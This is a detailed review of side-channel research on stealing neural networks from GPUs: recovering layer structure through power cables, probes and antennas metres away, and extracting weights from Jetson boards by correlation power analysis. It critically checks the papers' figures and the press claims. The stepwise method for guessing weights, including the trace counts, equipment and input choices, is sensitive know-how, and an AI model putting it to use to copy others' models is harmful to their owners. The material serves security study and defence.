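The recovered architectures worked about as well as the exact ones for fooling the target networks. How much the attacker gains from recovering an architecture depends on how well a guess would have worked. Against a ResNet, an attacker who guessed a different ResNet would have done nearly as well without any sensor. Against VGG-16, a ResNet-18 was a better substitute than VGG-16 itself. The gain was large when the target was unlike the obvious guesses, as with AlexNet. It was larger still for one of four uncommon networks that recognise handwritten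 digits. Attacks using the recovered architecture fooled that network 88% of the time, compared with at most 24% for attacks using the architectures of the other three.

More recently, Xiao, Feng and colleagues, in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, compared recovered architectures with an ensemble of several substitutes. This is a fairer comparison, since a real attacker does not know which guess is best. On CIFAR-10, the recovered architectures raised the success rate by about 23 percentage points on average. The largest gain was against a vision transformer, an image network that uses the same kind of layers as language models. With the recovered architecture, 59% of the examples fooled it, compared with 24% for the ensemble. Against ResNet-101, however, the recovered architecture and an ordinary ResNet-34 both succeeded 56% of the time.

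In all of these tests, the attacker could train the substitute on the same image dataset as the victim. An attacker without similar data would probably benefit less from knowing the architecture.

### Probes on the Jetson Nano

For *On Reverse Engineering Neural Network Implementation on GPU* (2021), Chmielewski and Weissbart removed the heatsink of a Jetson Nano and placed a probe above the chip. They recorded a billion samples per second, about 20,000 times the cable sensor's rate. Their target was a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and they mostly inspected the traces by eye instead of training a classifier.

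Each layer appeared as a separate burst of activity. Increasing the number of dense layers from four to five and then six added bursts that were easy to see, even though interruptions from other processes shifted their timing.

Layers with more neurons took longer to run. A GPU can perform only so many operations at once, so it needs several rounds to compute a layer that exceeds that limit. The researchers varied one layer from 30 to 100 neurons and averaged fifty measurements for each size. The running time rose roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, but noise and imperfect alignment made it difficult to detect a difference of a single neuron, so an attacker would get only an approximate count.

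Chmielewski and Weissbart identified the activation function by its duration. For a layer with 4,704 values, ReLU took 33.5 microseconds on average, tanh 36.0, sigmoid 43.3 and softmax 124.5. The longest ReLU and the shortest tanh both took 34 microseconds, so an attacker with a single measurement could confuse the two. Softmax took less than four times as long as ReLU on the GPU, compared with more than 100 times as long on the microcontroller in *CSI Neural Network*. The attacker needs to know the number of values first, because the duration depends on it.

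These durations also help explain why the cable sensor performed poorly on activation functions. It took one reading every 21 microseconds, so it would record a 34-microsecond ReLU only once or twice. Submitting many images at once makes each step last longer, which partly compensates for the slow sensor.

### Choosing from a list or rebuilding a design

In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) also used a Jetson Nano, but for a different task. They assumed that it was running one of 15 published convolutional networks and tried to identify which one. The candidates were seven EfficientNets, four MobileNets, three DenseNets and NASNetMobile, with 2.5 to 43.3 million parameters each.

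The traces differed visibly between architectures. The three DenseNets produced similar patterns but took different amounts of time. NASNetMobile took about as long as one of the EfficientNets, but its signal frequently dropped almost to zero. To identify architectures automatically, Horváth and colleagues trained a small neural network on traces from five copies of each design and tested it on three further copies. All the copies had different random weights, so the classifier had to recognise the architecture itself. It classified 99% of the 900 test traces correctly, using a single trace for each decision.

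The conditions favoured the attack. The researchers trained and tested on the same board and slowed its GPU to 76 MHz, less than a tenth of its maximum speed. In both Jetson studies, a pin on the board also signalled when the network was running, which a real attacker would have to work out from the trace.

The high accuracy is unsurprising, because choosing one of 15 published networks requires at most log₂ 15, or about 3.9, bits of information. If noise obscures part of a trace, the rest will usually still match one candidate better than the others. Identifying the network also reveals its kernel widths and layer sizes, since these are already public.

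Reconstructing an unseen design is a much larger problem. Xiao and colleagues calculate that a network of 100 layers, each one of five types, has about 10⁷⁰ possible sequences, without counting the layers' dimensions. Identifying one of these would take about 232 bits of information. Small errors also matter more, because a classifier that recognised each layer with 99% accuracy would get all 100 right only 37% of the time if its errors were independent.

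A classifier with a fixed list also fails when the victim's network is not on it. If it cannot reject a trace, it will output one of the 15 anyway. Horváth and colleagues acknowledge that their attack requires the right architecture to be in the training data, but they argue that developers often choose a published design because a new one is expensive to develop. In that case, the attacker learns which public design the victim chose, which can help with creating adversarial examples or with a later attack on the weights.

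Maia and colleagues could reconstruct a design that was not in their training data if it arranged known types of steps in a new order, but their classifier has no label for a new type of layer. Their rule that kernel widths are odd also excludes any design with even ones. To reconstruct networks on the Jetson, Horváth and colleagues suggest building a reference network one layer at a time and comparing the traces. They illustrated this with networks of two and three dense layers, where removing a layer or a ReLU visibly changed the trace.

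### The weights remain unknown

None of these attacks recovered any weights. An attacker who learns that a device is running the largest EfficientNet on the list still lacks its 43.3 million parameters, unless the owner used a published set. Otherwise, the attacker has to train the architecture from scratch, which requires suitable data and computing power. Maia and colleagues had to do this before their recovered networks could classify anything.

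Maia and colleagues found that the values had no effect on the cable signal, and the classifier on the Jetson worked because the weights barely affected the overall shape of a trace. Recovering weights requires finding the small differences that these methods do not use, so more recordings of the same kind would not have been enough.

Chmielewski and Weissbart expected that correlation analysis could recover a network's weights, although the GPU's parallel execution and closed-source software would make this difficult. They later succeeded, working with Horvath and others, in *BarraCUDA*. *Kraken*, by Horvath and colleagues, extended the attack to Tensor Cores. Xiao and colleagues recovered layers from farther away, with an antenna up to 6 m from the GPU.

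## Recovering a network's layers from metres away

Attaching a sensor to a GPU's power cable requires opening the computer. In *CLAIRVOYANCE* (2022), Liang, Zhan and colleagues instead used an antenna to read the number and types of a network's layers from 2 m away, both in the open and through a wall. To their knowledge, this was the first such attack on a GPU from a distance. Xiao and colleagues later automated the reading and extended the range to about 6 m with their ModelSpy attack. The NDSS Symposium (2026), a security conference, lists their paper among its award winners.

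### A radio signal from the memory clock

Callan and colleagues had shown that a computer's DRAM clock acts as a carrier whose strength varies with the program's memory use. A graphics card has its own memory and memory clock. Liang and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that NVIDIA cards emit a strong signal at one eighth of the memory's data rate, and that memory access changes the signal's strength.

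The data rate depends on the card's performance level, which the card changes to balance speed against power consumption. When the RTX 2080 started running a network, it switched to the second highest of its five levels and stayed there. The data rate at that level was 13,600 MHz, so the carrier was at 13,600 / 8 = 1,700 MHz.

This carrier is not a single steady tone. To meet limits on radio interference, the card keeps shifting its clock frequency slightly, which spreads the energy over a band of frequencies. At time t, the frequency is

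f(t) = f₀ + K · m(t)

where f₀ is the nominal frequency, m(t) a repeating pattern and K a constant. The shifts make it hard to filter out noise. A narrow filter loses part of the signal whenever the clock strays outside it, while a wide filter lets in noise from the whole band.

The pattern m(t) is undocumented, but it repeats, so an attacker can measure it on another card of the same model and then use software to undo the shifts in the recording. In the researchers' recordings, this gathered most of the energy into about 0.4 MHz, so they could discard everything outside a band 1.4 MHz wide. In one recording made through a wall, a convolutional layer was barely visible in the noise. Undoing the shifts before filtering preserved the layer's characteristic shape, which filtering alone removed along with the noise.

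### Why layers differ in their use of memory

To compute a layer, a GPU loads weights and inputs from DRAM, does the arithmetic and writes the results back. Some layers need much more arithmetic than others for each number they load. A convolutional layer with 64 kernels, each 3 × 3 pixels, has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights if its input has 64 numbers per pixel. On a 224 × 224 image, it uses each weight about 50,000 times, once at every position. A dense layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights but uses each only once per image, so the GPU spends a larger share of its time loading. ReLU needs hardly any arithmetic, but the GPU may still have to read every value and write it back.

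These differences were visible in the signal from the RTX 2080. The signal for a convolutional layer began with tall spikes, which Liang and colleagues attribute to intense data movement, then followed an arc and ended in a gap. The signal for a dense layer was even throughout. Sharp dips separated the layers, as they had in the cable sensor's signal.

Xiao and colleagues checked the connection between the signal and memory activity more directly. They used an NVIDIA profiling tool to record how often an RTX 3060 Ti read from and wrote to its memory, and compared the result with the signal from an antenna. The two rose and fell together in steps but differed in small details, probably because arithmetic and control circuits also affect the signal.

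### Reading the layers by eye

With the antenna 2 m from the computer, Liang and colleagues recorded two image-recognition networks, VGG16 and ResNet-18, and labelled the layers by eye. In the VGG16 trace, they marked all 13 convolutional and all three dense layers. They repeated the recordings through a drywall partition 16 cm thick, where the signal was weaker but they could still recognise the layers. Although they describe the attack as working from several metres away, they report no tests beyond 2 m.

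Short steps such as pooling and ReLU were hard to make out, so the researchers inferred them. If a convolutional layer took half as long as the one before it, a pooling step had probably shrunk the image in between. They assumed that a ReLU followed every convolutional or dense layer except the last, as in most such networks. These inferences relied on how people usually design networks, so they could fail on an unusual design.

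The researchers estimated each convolutional layer's dimensions from its duration. They timed 20 combinations of kernel width, stride and number of kernels at each of two image sizes. Many durations were far apart. With kernels 3 pixels wide and a stride of 1, for example, doubling the number of kernels from 64 to 128 increased the duration from about 27,500 to 52,800 samples, with a spread of less than 300. But 32 kernels 5 pixels wide took about 28,100 samples on the smaller image, with a spread of 540. An attacker who did not know the image size could easily confuse this layer with the 64-kernel layer. Averaging several runs would help only if the two durations really differ on the victim's card.

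Liang and colleagues call their results preliminary. They give no error rate, and they chose the networks themselves, so they knew which layers to look for. Giving the traces to someone who did not know the networks' layers would have been a stronger test. The attack also needs a large enough workload. A single image of 96 × 96 pixels was enough on the RTX 2080, but with three images of 28 × 28 pixels the layers became indistinguishable.

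### Listening at 5 GHz

ModelSpy used the same model of radio receiver but tuned it to 5 GHz rather than to the memory-clock signal, which is at one eighth of the data rate. Xiao and colleagues chose 5 GHz because it lies just below the 5.15–5.85 GHz band that Wi-Fi commonly uses. The antenna and receiver fitted in a 20-litre backpack.

To explain why a GPU should be audible there, the researchers write the signal as a product,

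s(t) = c(t) · d(t)

where c(t) is the carrier and d(t) represents the network's memory access. They model d(t) as a series of sudden steps,

d(t) = A₁u(t − t₁) + A₂u(t − t₂) + …

where each access changes the strength by an amount A at its own time, and u is 0 before that time and 1 after it. A sudden step contains a wide range of frequencies, so multiplying the carrier by many steps spreads its energy far from the original frequency. In the experiment, the same inference was detectable at every frequency the researchers tried between 5 and 6 GHz, although the memory clocks of all five GPUs they tested ran above 6 GHz.

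The formula doesn't fully explain this result. It predicts that signal strength falls in inverse proportion to the distance in frequency from the carrier, whose peaks lie within 10 MHz of the clock frequency. A memory clock above 6 GHz should therefore contribute very little at 5 GHz. Xiao and colleagues use the memory clock only as a representative example and also name voltage regulators and memory-refresh circuits as sources, so it is unclear which component produced most of the signal the antenna received. The attack works without identifying that component, but the uncertainty makes it harder to predict how strongly a different card would radiate.

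### From a noisy signal to a list of layers

The receiver took 8 million samples per second. Software removed isolated spikes and averaged the samples in groups of 800, leaving 10,000 readings per second. If the noise in each sample is independent, this averaging reduces the noise by a factor of about 28. It also makes the signal much coarser, with one reading every 100 microseconds, compared with one every 21 microseconds for the cable sensor. ResNet-101 runs in about 0.1 seconds on a fast GPU, which gives about 1,000 readings for its 101 layers and all the steps between them.

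Because there are so few readings per layer, their context is important. Xiao and colleagues used a transformer, a neural network that can relate every part of a sequence to every other part. The computation it needs grows with the square of the sequence's length, so they first shortened the signal 20-fold, then restored the original length before labelling each reading with a type of layer. Eleven small estimators then estimated each layer's dimensions, such as the width of a kernel or the size of a transformer layer. Each produced an estimate at every reading within a layer, and the most common estimate was used.

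Training such a system requires many labelled examples, partly because the same layer can look different from one network to the next and the attacker has to cover all the variants. Deep-learning software can compute a convolution in several ways and selects the one it estimates will be fastest. In one 12-layer network, it used matrix multiplication for some convolutions and Fourier transforms for others.

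Labelling antenna recordings is slow because the receiver and the GPU are not synchronised. The researchers therefore trained the system mainly on the profiling tool's records of memory access, which include exact times for each layer and which a script can collect unattended. They used records from 2,300 networks, then adjusted the system using antenna recordings of another 260. This raised the share of correctly labelled readings to 97.6%, from 92.5% with training on the antenna recordings alone. The profiling tool has to run only on the attacker's own computer.

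### What 97.6% and 94% measure

Xiao and colleagues tested ModelSpy on five consumer graphics cards: the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti. The antenna was 1 m from the computer except when they were testing the effect of distance or walls. They trained the system separately for each card and, each time, tested it on 260 networks that were not in the training data.

The 97.6% in press reports is the share of readings given the correct layer label, averaged over all five cards. The 94.0% is the share of estimated dimensions that matched the real ones. Neither figure is the chance of recovering a whole network correctly.

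A better measure of the recovered sequence is the number of corrections it needs per layer of the real network, the score Maia and colleagues used for their cable sensor. ModelSpy averaged 0.14. The test networks averaged about 15 layers, so a typical result needed about two corrections. This is compatible with 97.6% of the readings being right, because a short layer accounts for few readings but counts as much in the sequence as a long one.

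The score varied with the type of network. Variants of AlexNet averaged 0.046, VGG 0.079 and BERT, a language model built from transformer layers, 0.093. ResNet-50 scored 0.15 and ResNet-101 scored 0.20, so about one in five of ResNet-101's steps needed correcting. ModelSpy was also less reliable on the dimensions of dense layers (84.2% correct) and recurrent LSTM layers (78.3%), both of which consist of short operations.

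For comparison, the researchers trained the method of Maia and colleagues on the same antenna recordings, after applying their own noise removal. That method labelled 87.1% of the readings correctly, and its sequences scored 0.49. Maia and colleagues had reported 0.118 with the sensor on the cable, although with different networks and GPUs. The researchers' better analysis therefore made up for much of what the signal lost before reaching the antenna.

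The recovered networks also performed within one percentage point of the originals when the researchers trained both on CIFAR-10. This is weak evidence that the copies were exact, because even ResNet-101 came that close despite the high error rate in its recovery.

### Distance, walls and Wi-Fi

Xiao and colleagues used a single card, the RTX 3060 Ti, to measure the effect of distance and obstacles, testing 100 unfamiliar networks in each condition.

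| Condition | Readings labelled correctly (%) | Dimensions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear line of sight | 97.1 | 88.4 |
| Behind glass | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Behind wood | 96.0 | 87.7 |
| Behind concrete | 96.1 | 85.7 |
| 5 m away | 86.7 | 81.7 |
| Wi-Fi access point 2 m from the computer | 96.6 | 85.5 |
| Wi-Fi access point 1 m from the computer | 88.4 | 80.7 |

Press accounts differ on the attack's accuracy through walls. Piacente (2026), in *Cómo los hackers pueden infiltrarse en servidores de IA con una antena*, reports 90.1% and 85.7%. The 85.7% is the share of correct dimensions behind concrete, the worst result of the three walls. The 90.1% comes from the researchers' statement that layer labelling stayed above 90.1% in all conditions. That statement is true, but every measured value was at least 96.0%, so 90.1% is not the result for any wall. Popular Science gives the more accurate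 figure of roughly 96%.

The accounts also differ on the range. Piacente gives 5 m, while AlphaGalileo's *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed*, a press release about the research, gives 6 m. Both figures come from the paper. The 86.7% and 81.7% in the table were measured at 5 m, but Xiao and colleagues consider the attack effective up to 6 m, so 6 m is the correct maximum range with this equipment. At 7 m, only 42.3% of the readings had the right label. In a preliminary experiment, a dish antenna worked from more than 10 m, but the researchers give no accuracy for it.

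The 97.6% accuracy applies at 1 m, although the press release puts it next to the 6 m range, which could suggest that the attack achieves both at once. Xiao and colleagues also don't report a test that combined a wall with a distance of several metres. An attacker in a corridor would often face both, and the losses would add up.

The Wi-Fi access point transmitted at 5.18 GHz, close to the frequency of the attack, while another device downloaded data through it at about 240 megabits per second. Placed 1 m from the computer, it reduced ModelSpy's accuracy about as much as moving the antenna from 1 m to 5 m. The researchers take this as a sign that jamming could be a defence. A Wi-Fi transmitter is a poor substitute for a second GPU, because two cards of the same model running similar networks would emit similar signals, which a filter that removes isolated spikes could not separate.

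### Unfamiliar networks, cards and software

Unlike the classifier that picked one of 15 published networks on the Jetson Nano, ModelSpy does not choose from a list, and its attacker does not need to know the network's family, the image size or the batch size. The test networks still resembled the training networks, because Xiao and colleagues generated all 2,820 together and divided them at random. Some were variants of AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and BERT, and the others were random combinations of common layers. Each test network was a new combination of familiar parts. The researchers acknowledge that designs with features missing from the training data, such as kernels of even width, are difficult to recover.

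They also used large batches, from 64 to 784 images at a time. A server that handles one image at a time would finish each layer sooner and leave fewer readings to label. Liang and colleagues detected layers with a single image, but they took many more readings per second than the 10,000 that ModelSpy keeps.

Accuracy fell when the attacker trained on a different card model from the victim's. A system trained on one of the three RTX 30-series cards and tested on another labelled 91.6% of the readings correctly on average. Between the two 40-series cards, the average was 85.5%. (The paper's text swaps these two averages, but its individual results support this order.) Across the two series, the average dropped to 70.5%, and only about 68% of the dimensions were right. As with the cable sensor, an attacker who does not know the victim's card would have to train on several.

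Accuracy also depended on the software running the network. A system trained on networks running in PyTorch, a deep-learning library, labelled 97.1% of the readings correctly for other PyTorch networks but only 66.9% for networks running in TensorFlow, another such library. A system trained on TensorFlow networks labelled 82.8% correctly for PyTorch networks. Training on both raised accuracy to 97.5% for PyTorch and 95.0% for TensorFlow. Maia and colleagues had kept their software constant, so the size of this effect had been unknown.

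In every test, the target was one computer running its network on one GPU. Of the five cards, the one with the most memory has 16 GB, enough for at most 8 billion weights at 16 bits each. Larger language models often run on several GPUs that each compute some of the layers, so the GPUs' signals would overlap at the antenna. Xiao and colleagues suggest separating the signals with several antennas but leave this to future work.

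ModelSpy's evidence on language models is thin in other ways too. The paper reports accuracy for variants of BERT, which is small by current standards. For newer models, it shows traces with repeating patterns, one labelled Llama and another ChatGPT, but no accuracy figures. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers, so that trace presumably came from a smaller model of the same kind. A repeating pattern could reveal the number of layers, but someone would have to test whether ModelSpy also gets each layer's dimensions right.

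### "Infiltrating" a server

The attack uses a commercially available antenna that only receives, so it gives the attacker no access to the victim's files, network or user accounts. The targets were computers with consumer graphics cards, not data-centre servers. Piacente's headline, that hackers can infiltrate AI servers with such an antenna, is therefore misleading on both points.

Xiao and colleagues recovered the architecture, often with a few errors. As Popular Science points out, the attack cannot recover the weights, the training data or the source code. The architecture may be enough for someone who wants to build a substitute model and use it to fool an image classifier. It would save someone copying a commercial language model some design work, but not the cost of training.

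More accurate labelling would not let ModelSpy recover a network's weights, because its readings are even coarser than the cable sensor's and average out the contribution of any single weight. Liang and colleagues also state that their method cannot recover a network's parameters.

Weights may nevertheless leak at a distance. In what they call an exploratory analysis, Horvath and colleagues looked for signs of this leakage with an antenna 1 m from a GPU, behind glass. Their full attacks on weights, which began with small Jetson boards, relied on a probe within millimetres of the hardware.

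## Extracting weights from Jetson boards

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues used small differences between traces to recover weights from the GPUs of the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. To their knowledge, nobody had previously extracted a network's parameters from a GPU by physical measurement. Earlier attacks on weights had targeted microcontrollers and FPGAs (chips with reconfigurable circuits). The fastest of those chips with a published clock speed ran at 320 MHz, about a third of the Jetson Nano's 921 MHz.

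The first version of the work, from 2023, attacked a test network with two kernels of five weights each. The version Horvath and colleagues published at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025 extended the attack to layers of EfficientNet-B0, a well-known image-recognition network, and to the Orin Nano.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker has to know the network's architecture, for example from one of the attacks that recover layers from a trace. Otherwise the attacker does not know how many weights there are or when each multiplication happens.

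The attacker also needs physical access. Horvath and colleagues removed the heatsinks from both boards, cooled the chips with an external fan and held a near-field probe beside them. On the Jetson Nano, they could extract weights from signals measured at a spot on the chip's surface or between two capacitors in the power-supply circuit. They chose to measure between the capacitors because finding the right spot on the chip required a detailed scan. Their oscilloscope took 10 billion samples per second, or about eleven per clock cycle.

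Third, the attacker needs a profiling device that can run the same architecture with any weights. The researchers believe an attacker without one could search all possible intermediate values instead, but they expected this to take a long time and did not try it.

Finally, the attacker has to know the network's input for every trace. Random inputs are enough to recover 16-bit weights, but for most 8-bit weights the attacker has to choose the inputs.

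Someone who has bought a product with a Jetson board inside, such as a drone or a traffic camera, could meet these conditions, because they can open it, show it any image and buy a second board. Someone who can only send requests to a neural network over the internet meets none of the physical conditions.

### Guessing one weight at a time

A kernel with nine weights multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the products. If only the final sum leaked, an attacker would have to guess all nine weights together, which for 16-bit weights means 2¹⁴⁴ combinations.

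However, no single GPU instruction can take in an arbitrary number of weights and inputs. The program therefore computes a convolution in steps and keeps the running total, or partial sum, in a register. In the simplest case, each step adds one product:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ

Each partial sum depends on only one more weight than the previous one. An attacker who has recovered the earlier weights can calculate sⱼ₋₁, and then the sⱼ that each possible value of wⱼ would produce. Recovering nine 16-bit weights this way takes at most 9 × 2¹⁶ (about 590,000) guesses.

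Suppose the previous sum is 12, which is 001100 in binary, and the attacker has traces for the inputs 5, 1 and 2. If the weight is 3, the new sums are 27, 15 and 18. If it is 4, they are 32, 16 and 20. For each input, the number of bits that flip when the new sum overwrites the old one differs between the two weights.

| Input | New sum if w = 3 | Bits flipped | New sum if w = 4 | Bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
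| 5 | 27 (011011) | 4 | 32 (100000) | 3 |
| 1 | 15 (001111) | 2 | 16 (010000) | 3 |
| 2 | 18 (010010) | 4 | 20 (010100) | 2 |

Suppose the signal during this update measures 61, 55 and 60 in the three traces. These invented readings have a correlation of 0.99 with the predictions for 3 and −0.36 with those for 4, so the attacker would choose 3. In a real attack, the earlier inputs differ between traces too, so the attacker recalculates the previous sum for each trace.

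Real correlations are far weaker, on a scale of about 0.01 to 0.02 in plots that Horvath and colleagues presented at a hardware-security conference in 2024. Two unrelated series of N measurements typically have a correlation of about 1/√N by chance. With 1,000 traces, this is about 0.03, which would hide the correct guess among thousands of wrong ones. With a million traces, it falls to 0.001. Wrong guesses close to the true weight are harder to rule out, because their predictions resemble the correct ones.

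### Why the first weight can be difficult

The register starts at zero, so when the first product in a sum is added, the number of bits that flip is the product's Hamming weight, the number of 1s in its binary form. With integers, this makes some weights indistinguishable. For the inputs 5, 1 and 2, a weight of 3 gives products of 15, 3 and 6, while a weight of 6 gives 30, 6 and 12. Doubling a number shifts its binary digits left without changing how many are 1, so both weights flip 4, 2 and 2 bits. The two weights can be told apart when a later product is added to a register that holds 12. The same inputs then flip 4, 2 and 4 bits if the weight is 3, and 3, 4 and 2 bits if it is 6.

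Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, studied this problem in simulations and on an FPGA running at 1 MHz. On the FPGA, they could not identify the first 8-bit weight from its own product, even with 100,000 traces and only one multiplication at a time. Loading the next input dominated the signal at that moment. They succeeded with about 20,000 traces when they targeted the second partial sum and guessed the first two weights together, which required testing 2¹⁶ pairs.

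*Kraken* also recommends guessing the first two weights of a kernel together. The problem is probably less severe for the 16-bit floating-point weights on the Jetson Nano, because doubling a floating-point number changes its exponent instead of shifting all its bits.

### Finding the right moment

The attack has two phases. In the first, the attacker works out which partial sums the GPU computes and when each one leaks.

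NVIDIA's TensorRT software compiles a trained network into a program for the GPU. Horvath and colleagues used an NVIDIA tool to translate the compiled program into readable instructions. The program for a convolutional layer had three parts. The first part set up 64 registers for partial sums, the second did the multiplications, and the third added the biases and applied ReLU. The threads waited for one another between parts, and the signal dropped almost to zero, so the researchers could find each part in the traces by eye.

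The attacker also has to know which version of the program the victim is running. In the 2023 experiments, TensorRT did not always use the same version of a layer when several similar ones were available. The researchers attacked the combination of versions it used more than half the time. Even then, only about 40% of the traces showed the same pattern in the second layer, although the first layer looked alike in all of them.

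Horvath and colleagues ran the fixed-versus-random test once per weight on a profiling device to find when each weight in the kernel leaks. For a few weights, they also checked for false positives by correlating the traces with the expected number of bit flips.

About 30,000 traces were enough to show a leak from one 16-bit weight, with a t value only slightly above the threshold of 4.5. The bias leaked much more clearly, with a t value of around 40 in the 2024 slides. The test is slow because TensorRT has to set up the network again each time a weight changes.

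This preparation cuts the calculations needed for each guess by a factor of 12,500. A trace of the first layer with 16-bit weights contains 400,000 samples and covers 40 microseconds. Once the researchers knew where a weight leaked, they needed only 32 samples, which cover about three clock cycles.

### Testing the guesses

In the second phase, the attacker records traces from the target device while it processes known inputs, then uses correlation analysis to test the guesses. One set of traces is enough to recover all the 16-bit weights. After recovering one weight, the attacker uses it to calculate the next partial sum, then analyzes the same traces again to recover the next weight.

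Horvath and colleagues assumed that every weight lay between −5 and 5, since most weights in trained networks do. This left 35,330 of the 65,536 possible 16-bit patterns. The restriction removes less than half of them because floating-point numbers are closest together around zero. The attack worked both with the Hamming distance between successive sums as the leakage model and with the Hamming weight of the new sum alone.

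The calculation took five to six minutes per weight on an RTX 3080, a consumer graphics card. The researchers' own program tested guesses, samples and groups of traces in parallel. With millions of traces, it was usually about ten times as fast as an existing program running on a desktop processor.

Biases come last in each kernel. The attacker predicts how many bits flip when the GPU adds the bias to the finished sum. EfficientNet-B0's convolutional layers have no biases, so the researchers added some to the first layer to test this step. They recovered one of them with 5 million traces.

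The second layer's inputs are the outputs of the first. Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) explain in *Guess My Weight* that an attacker generally doesn't know the inputs to later layers until they have recovered the earlier parameters. After recovering the first layer, the attacker can run it on an ordinary computer to calculate the second layer's inputs for each trace. The same recordings can then be used for both layers if they are long enough to cover both. A wrong weight in the first layer would make some of these calculated inputs wrong, which would weaken the correlations in the second.

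### Why 8-bit weights can be harder than 16-bit ones

An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so it should be much easier to guess than a 16-bit one. Horvath and colleagues made this point in their 2024 slides, when they had attacked only the Jetson Nano. They later found that the Orin Nano's GPU often combines four 8-bit weights in a single step, which can make the search far larger.

The Jetson Nano stores two 16-bit numbers in each 32-bit register. One instruction multiplies both by their inputs and adds each product to a separate total in its own half of a third register. The program combines the two totals only at the end. Until then, each step adds a product involving only one new weight to each half, so the attacker can guess that weight without also guessing the other, though activity in the other half adds some noise.

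For 8-bit weights, the program uses an instruction that takes four weights and four inputs at once. NVIDIA introduced 8-bit instructions of this type to speed up work that does not need high precision. The GPU adds the four products together before it writes the result to the register:

s_new = s_old + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

No register update depends on w₁ alone, so the attacker must guess all four weights together. This raises the number of candidates from 2⁸, or 256, to 2³², or about 4.3 billion. The Jetson Nano attack tested 35,330 candidates in about five minutes. At that speed, one RTX 3080 would need more than a year to recover just four weights.

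The problem disappears if three of the four inputs are zero. Their products are then zero too, and the equation shrinks to

s_new = s_old + w₁x₁

The EfficientNet test on the Orin Nano used a network with one input channel, as for greyscale images, so each partial sum gained only one weight, which has 256 possible values. Colour images have three channels, so each partial sum would gain three weights at once and the attacker would have to test 2²⁴ (about 17 million) candidates. An attacker who can choose the image can set two of the three colours to zero, which again leaves 256 candidates.

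The other inputs can be nonzero as long as they stay the same in every trace. Horvath and colleagues point out in *Kraken* that the attacker then also has to guess their fixed contribution to the sum, which makes the search larger.

### Results on the two boards

The table gives the results for the layers of EfficientNet-B0.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| GPU clock | 921 MHz | 625 MHz |
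| Type of weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Layers attacked successfully | First two | First only |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Biases | Recovered | Not recovered |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to record them | About 10 days | About a day |

These trace counts are upper limits, and some parameters needed far fewer. The 2024 slides show one first-layer weight recovered on the Jetson Nano with about 2 million traces. The average on the Orin Nano was 300,000. The boards differ in their GPUs, clock speeds and the type of weights they used, so the results do not show which difference made the Orin Nano easier to attack.

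The paper plots the candidate rank for only a few individual weights and biases. These plots are good evidence that the method works, but they do not show how reliably it worked across all the parameters in the table. The paper also describes the experiment as extracting "a kernel" from the first two layers, although a single kernel would have far fewer than 9,564 parameters.

Recovering all 9,564 parameters at five to six minutes each would take 33 to 40 days on a single RTX 3080. An attacker can shorten this by using more cards, because kernels can be recovered independently, but the weights within each kernel have to be recovered in order.

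In their slides, the researchers estimated that extracting a network with 5 million weights, roughly the size of EfficientNet-B0, would cost $50,000 to $60,000. At five minutes each, 5 million weights take about 417,000 hours of computation, so the estimate implies a price of 12 to 14 cents an hour for a card. It appears to leave out the cost of recording the traces and finding when each weight leaks. It also assumes that every weight can be guessed separately.

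### More images and more neurons

A server or camera may process several images together. Horvath and colleagues tested whether this protects the weights by increasing the batch size on the Orin Nano from 1 to 16 images. The number of threads in the first layer rose from 512 to 7,232, but 500,000 traces were still enough to recover a weight, compared with an average of 300,000 for a single image.

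Most of the additional threads do not run at the same moment, because each scheduler issues instructions for at most 32 threads at a time. The computation takes longer, but the noise at any one instant increases much less. A larger batch also gives the attacker more partial sums per trace that depend on the same weight. *BarraCUDA* did not use these additional sums, but *Kraken* later did.

The work of Brosch and colleagues suggests another reason parallel threads did not defeat the attack. They measured the power draw of a whole FPGA on which several units multiplied the same input by different weights. With eight or more units, wrong guesses of the weights matched the signal better than any correct guess. Because every unit's activity depended on the same input, a wrong guess could match the combined activity by accident, and recording more traces would not remove the match. On a GPU, many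 of the threads that run together work on different inputs. If those inputs are unrelated, the other threads' activity behaves like random noise, which averaging reduces.

Horvath and colleagues also attacked a separate network on the Orin Nano with a single dense layer of 784 inputs and 512 neurons, for a total of 401,408 weights. Its instructions combined four weights at a time, so the researchers chose inputs in which three of every four values were zero. They again needed about 300,000 traces on average to recover a weight.

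All the neurons in a dense layer receive the same inputs, so the attacker can reuse the same traces for every neuron. Four sets of recordings, each with a different one of the four positions left non-zero, should in principle cover the whole layer, though the computation still grows with the number of weights. The researchers plot the recovery of one weight in the first neuron and do not claim to have extracted all 401,408.

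### The limits of the attack

Horvath and colleagues did not extract a complete network. The 9,564 parameters they recovered are about 0.2% of a network with 5 million. They say extracting all of a model's 16-bit parameters would require more computing power than they had, but that a well-funded company or state could obtain enough. They expect deeper layers with 16-bit weights to require the same number of traces, because the attack doesn't depend on special assumptions about a layer's inputs, but they tested this only as far as the second layer.

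The target weights were random rather than trained. Correlation analysis does not depend on where the weights come from, and Brosch and colleagues got similar results on their FPGA with weights from a trained layer. Those were 8-bit integers, however, and very small floating-point weights could be harder to recover. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 16-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.008 apart. If the running total is 12, a weight of 0.001 and an input of 2 add only 0.002, which the GPU rounds away, so no bits flip and the trace contains no information about the weight's exact value. Traces with a smaller running total would still help, and an error in such a small weight would usually do little harm to the copied network. The four weights plotted in the paper all had magnitudes between 0.5 and 0.9.

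Other programs running on the GPU could add noise. The researchers consider this less likely on a small GPU, because a neural network may use nearly all of the GPU's resources and force other programs to wait. They did not report an attack with other programs running.

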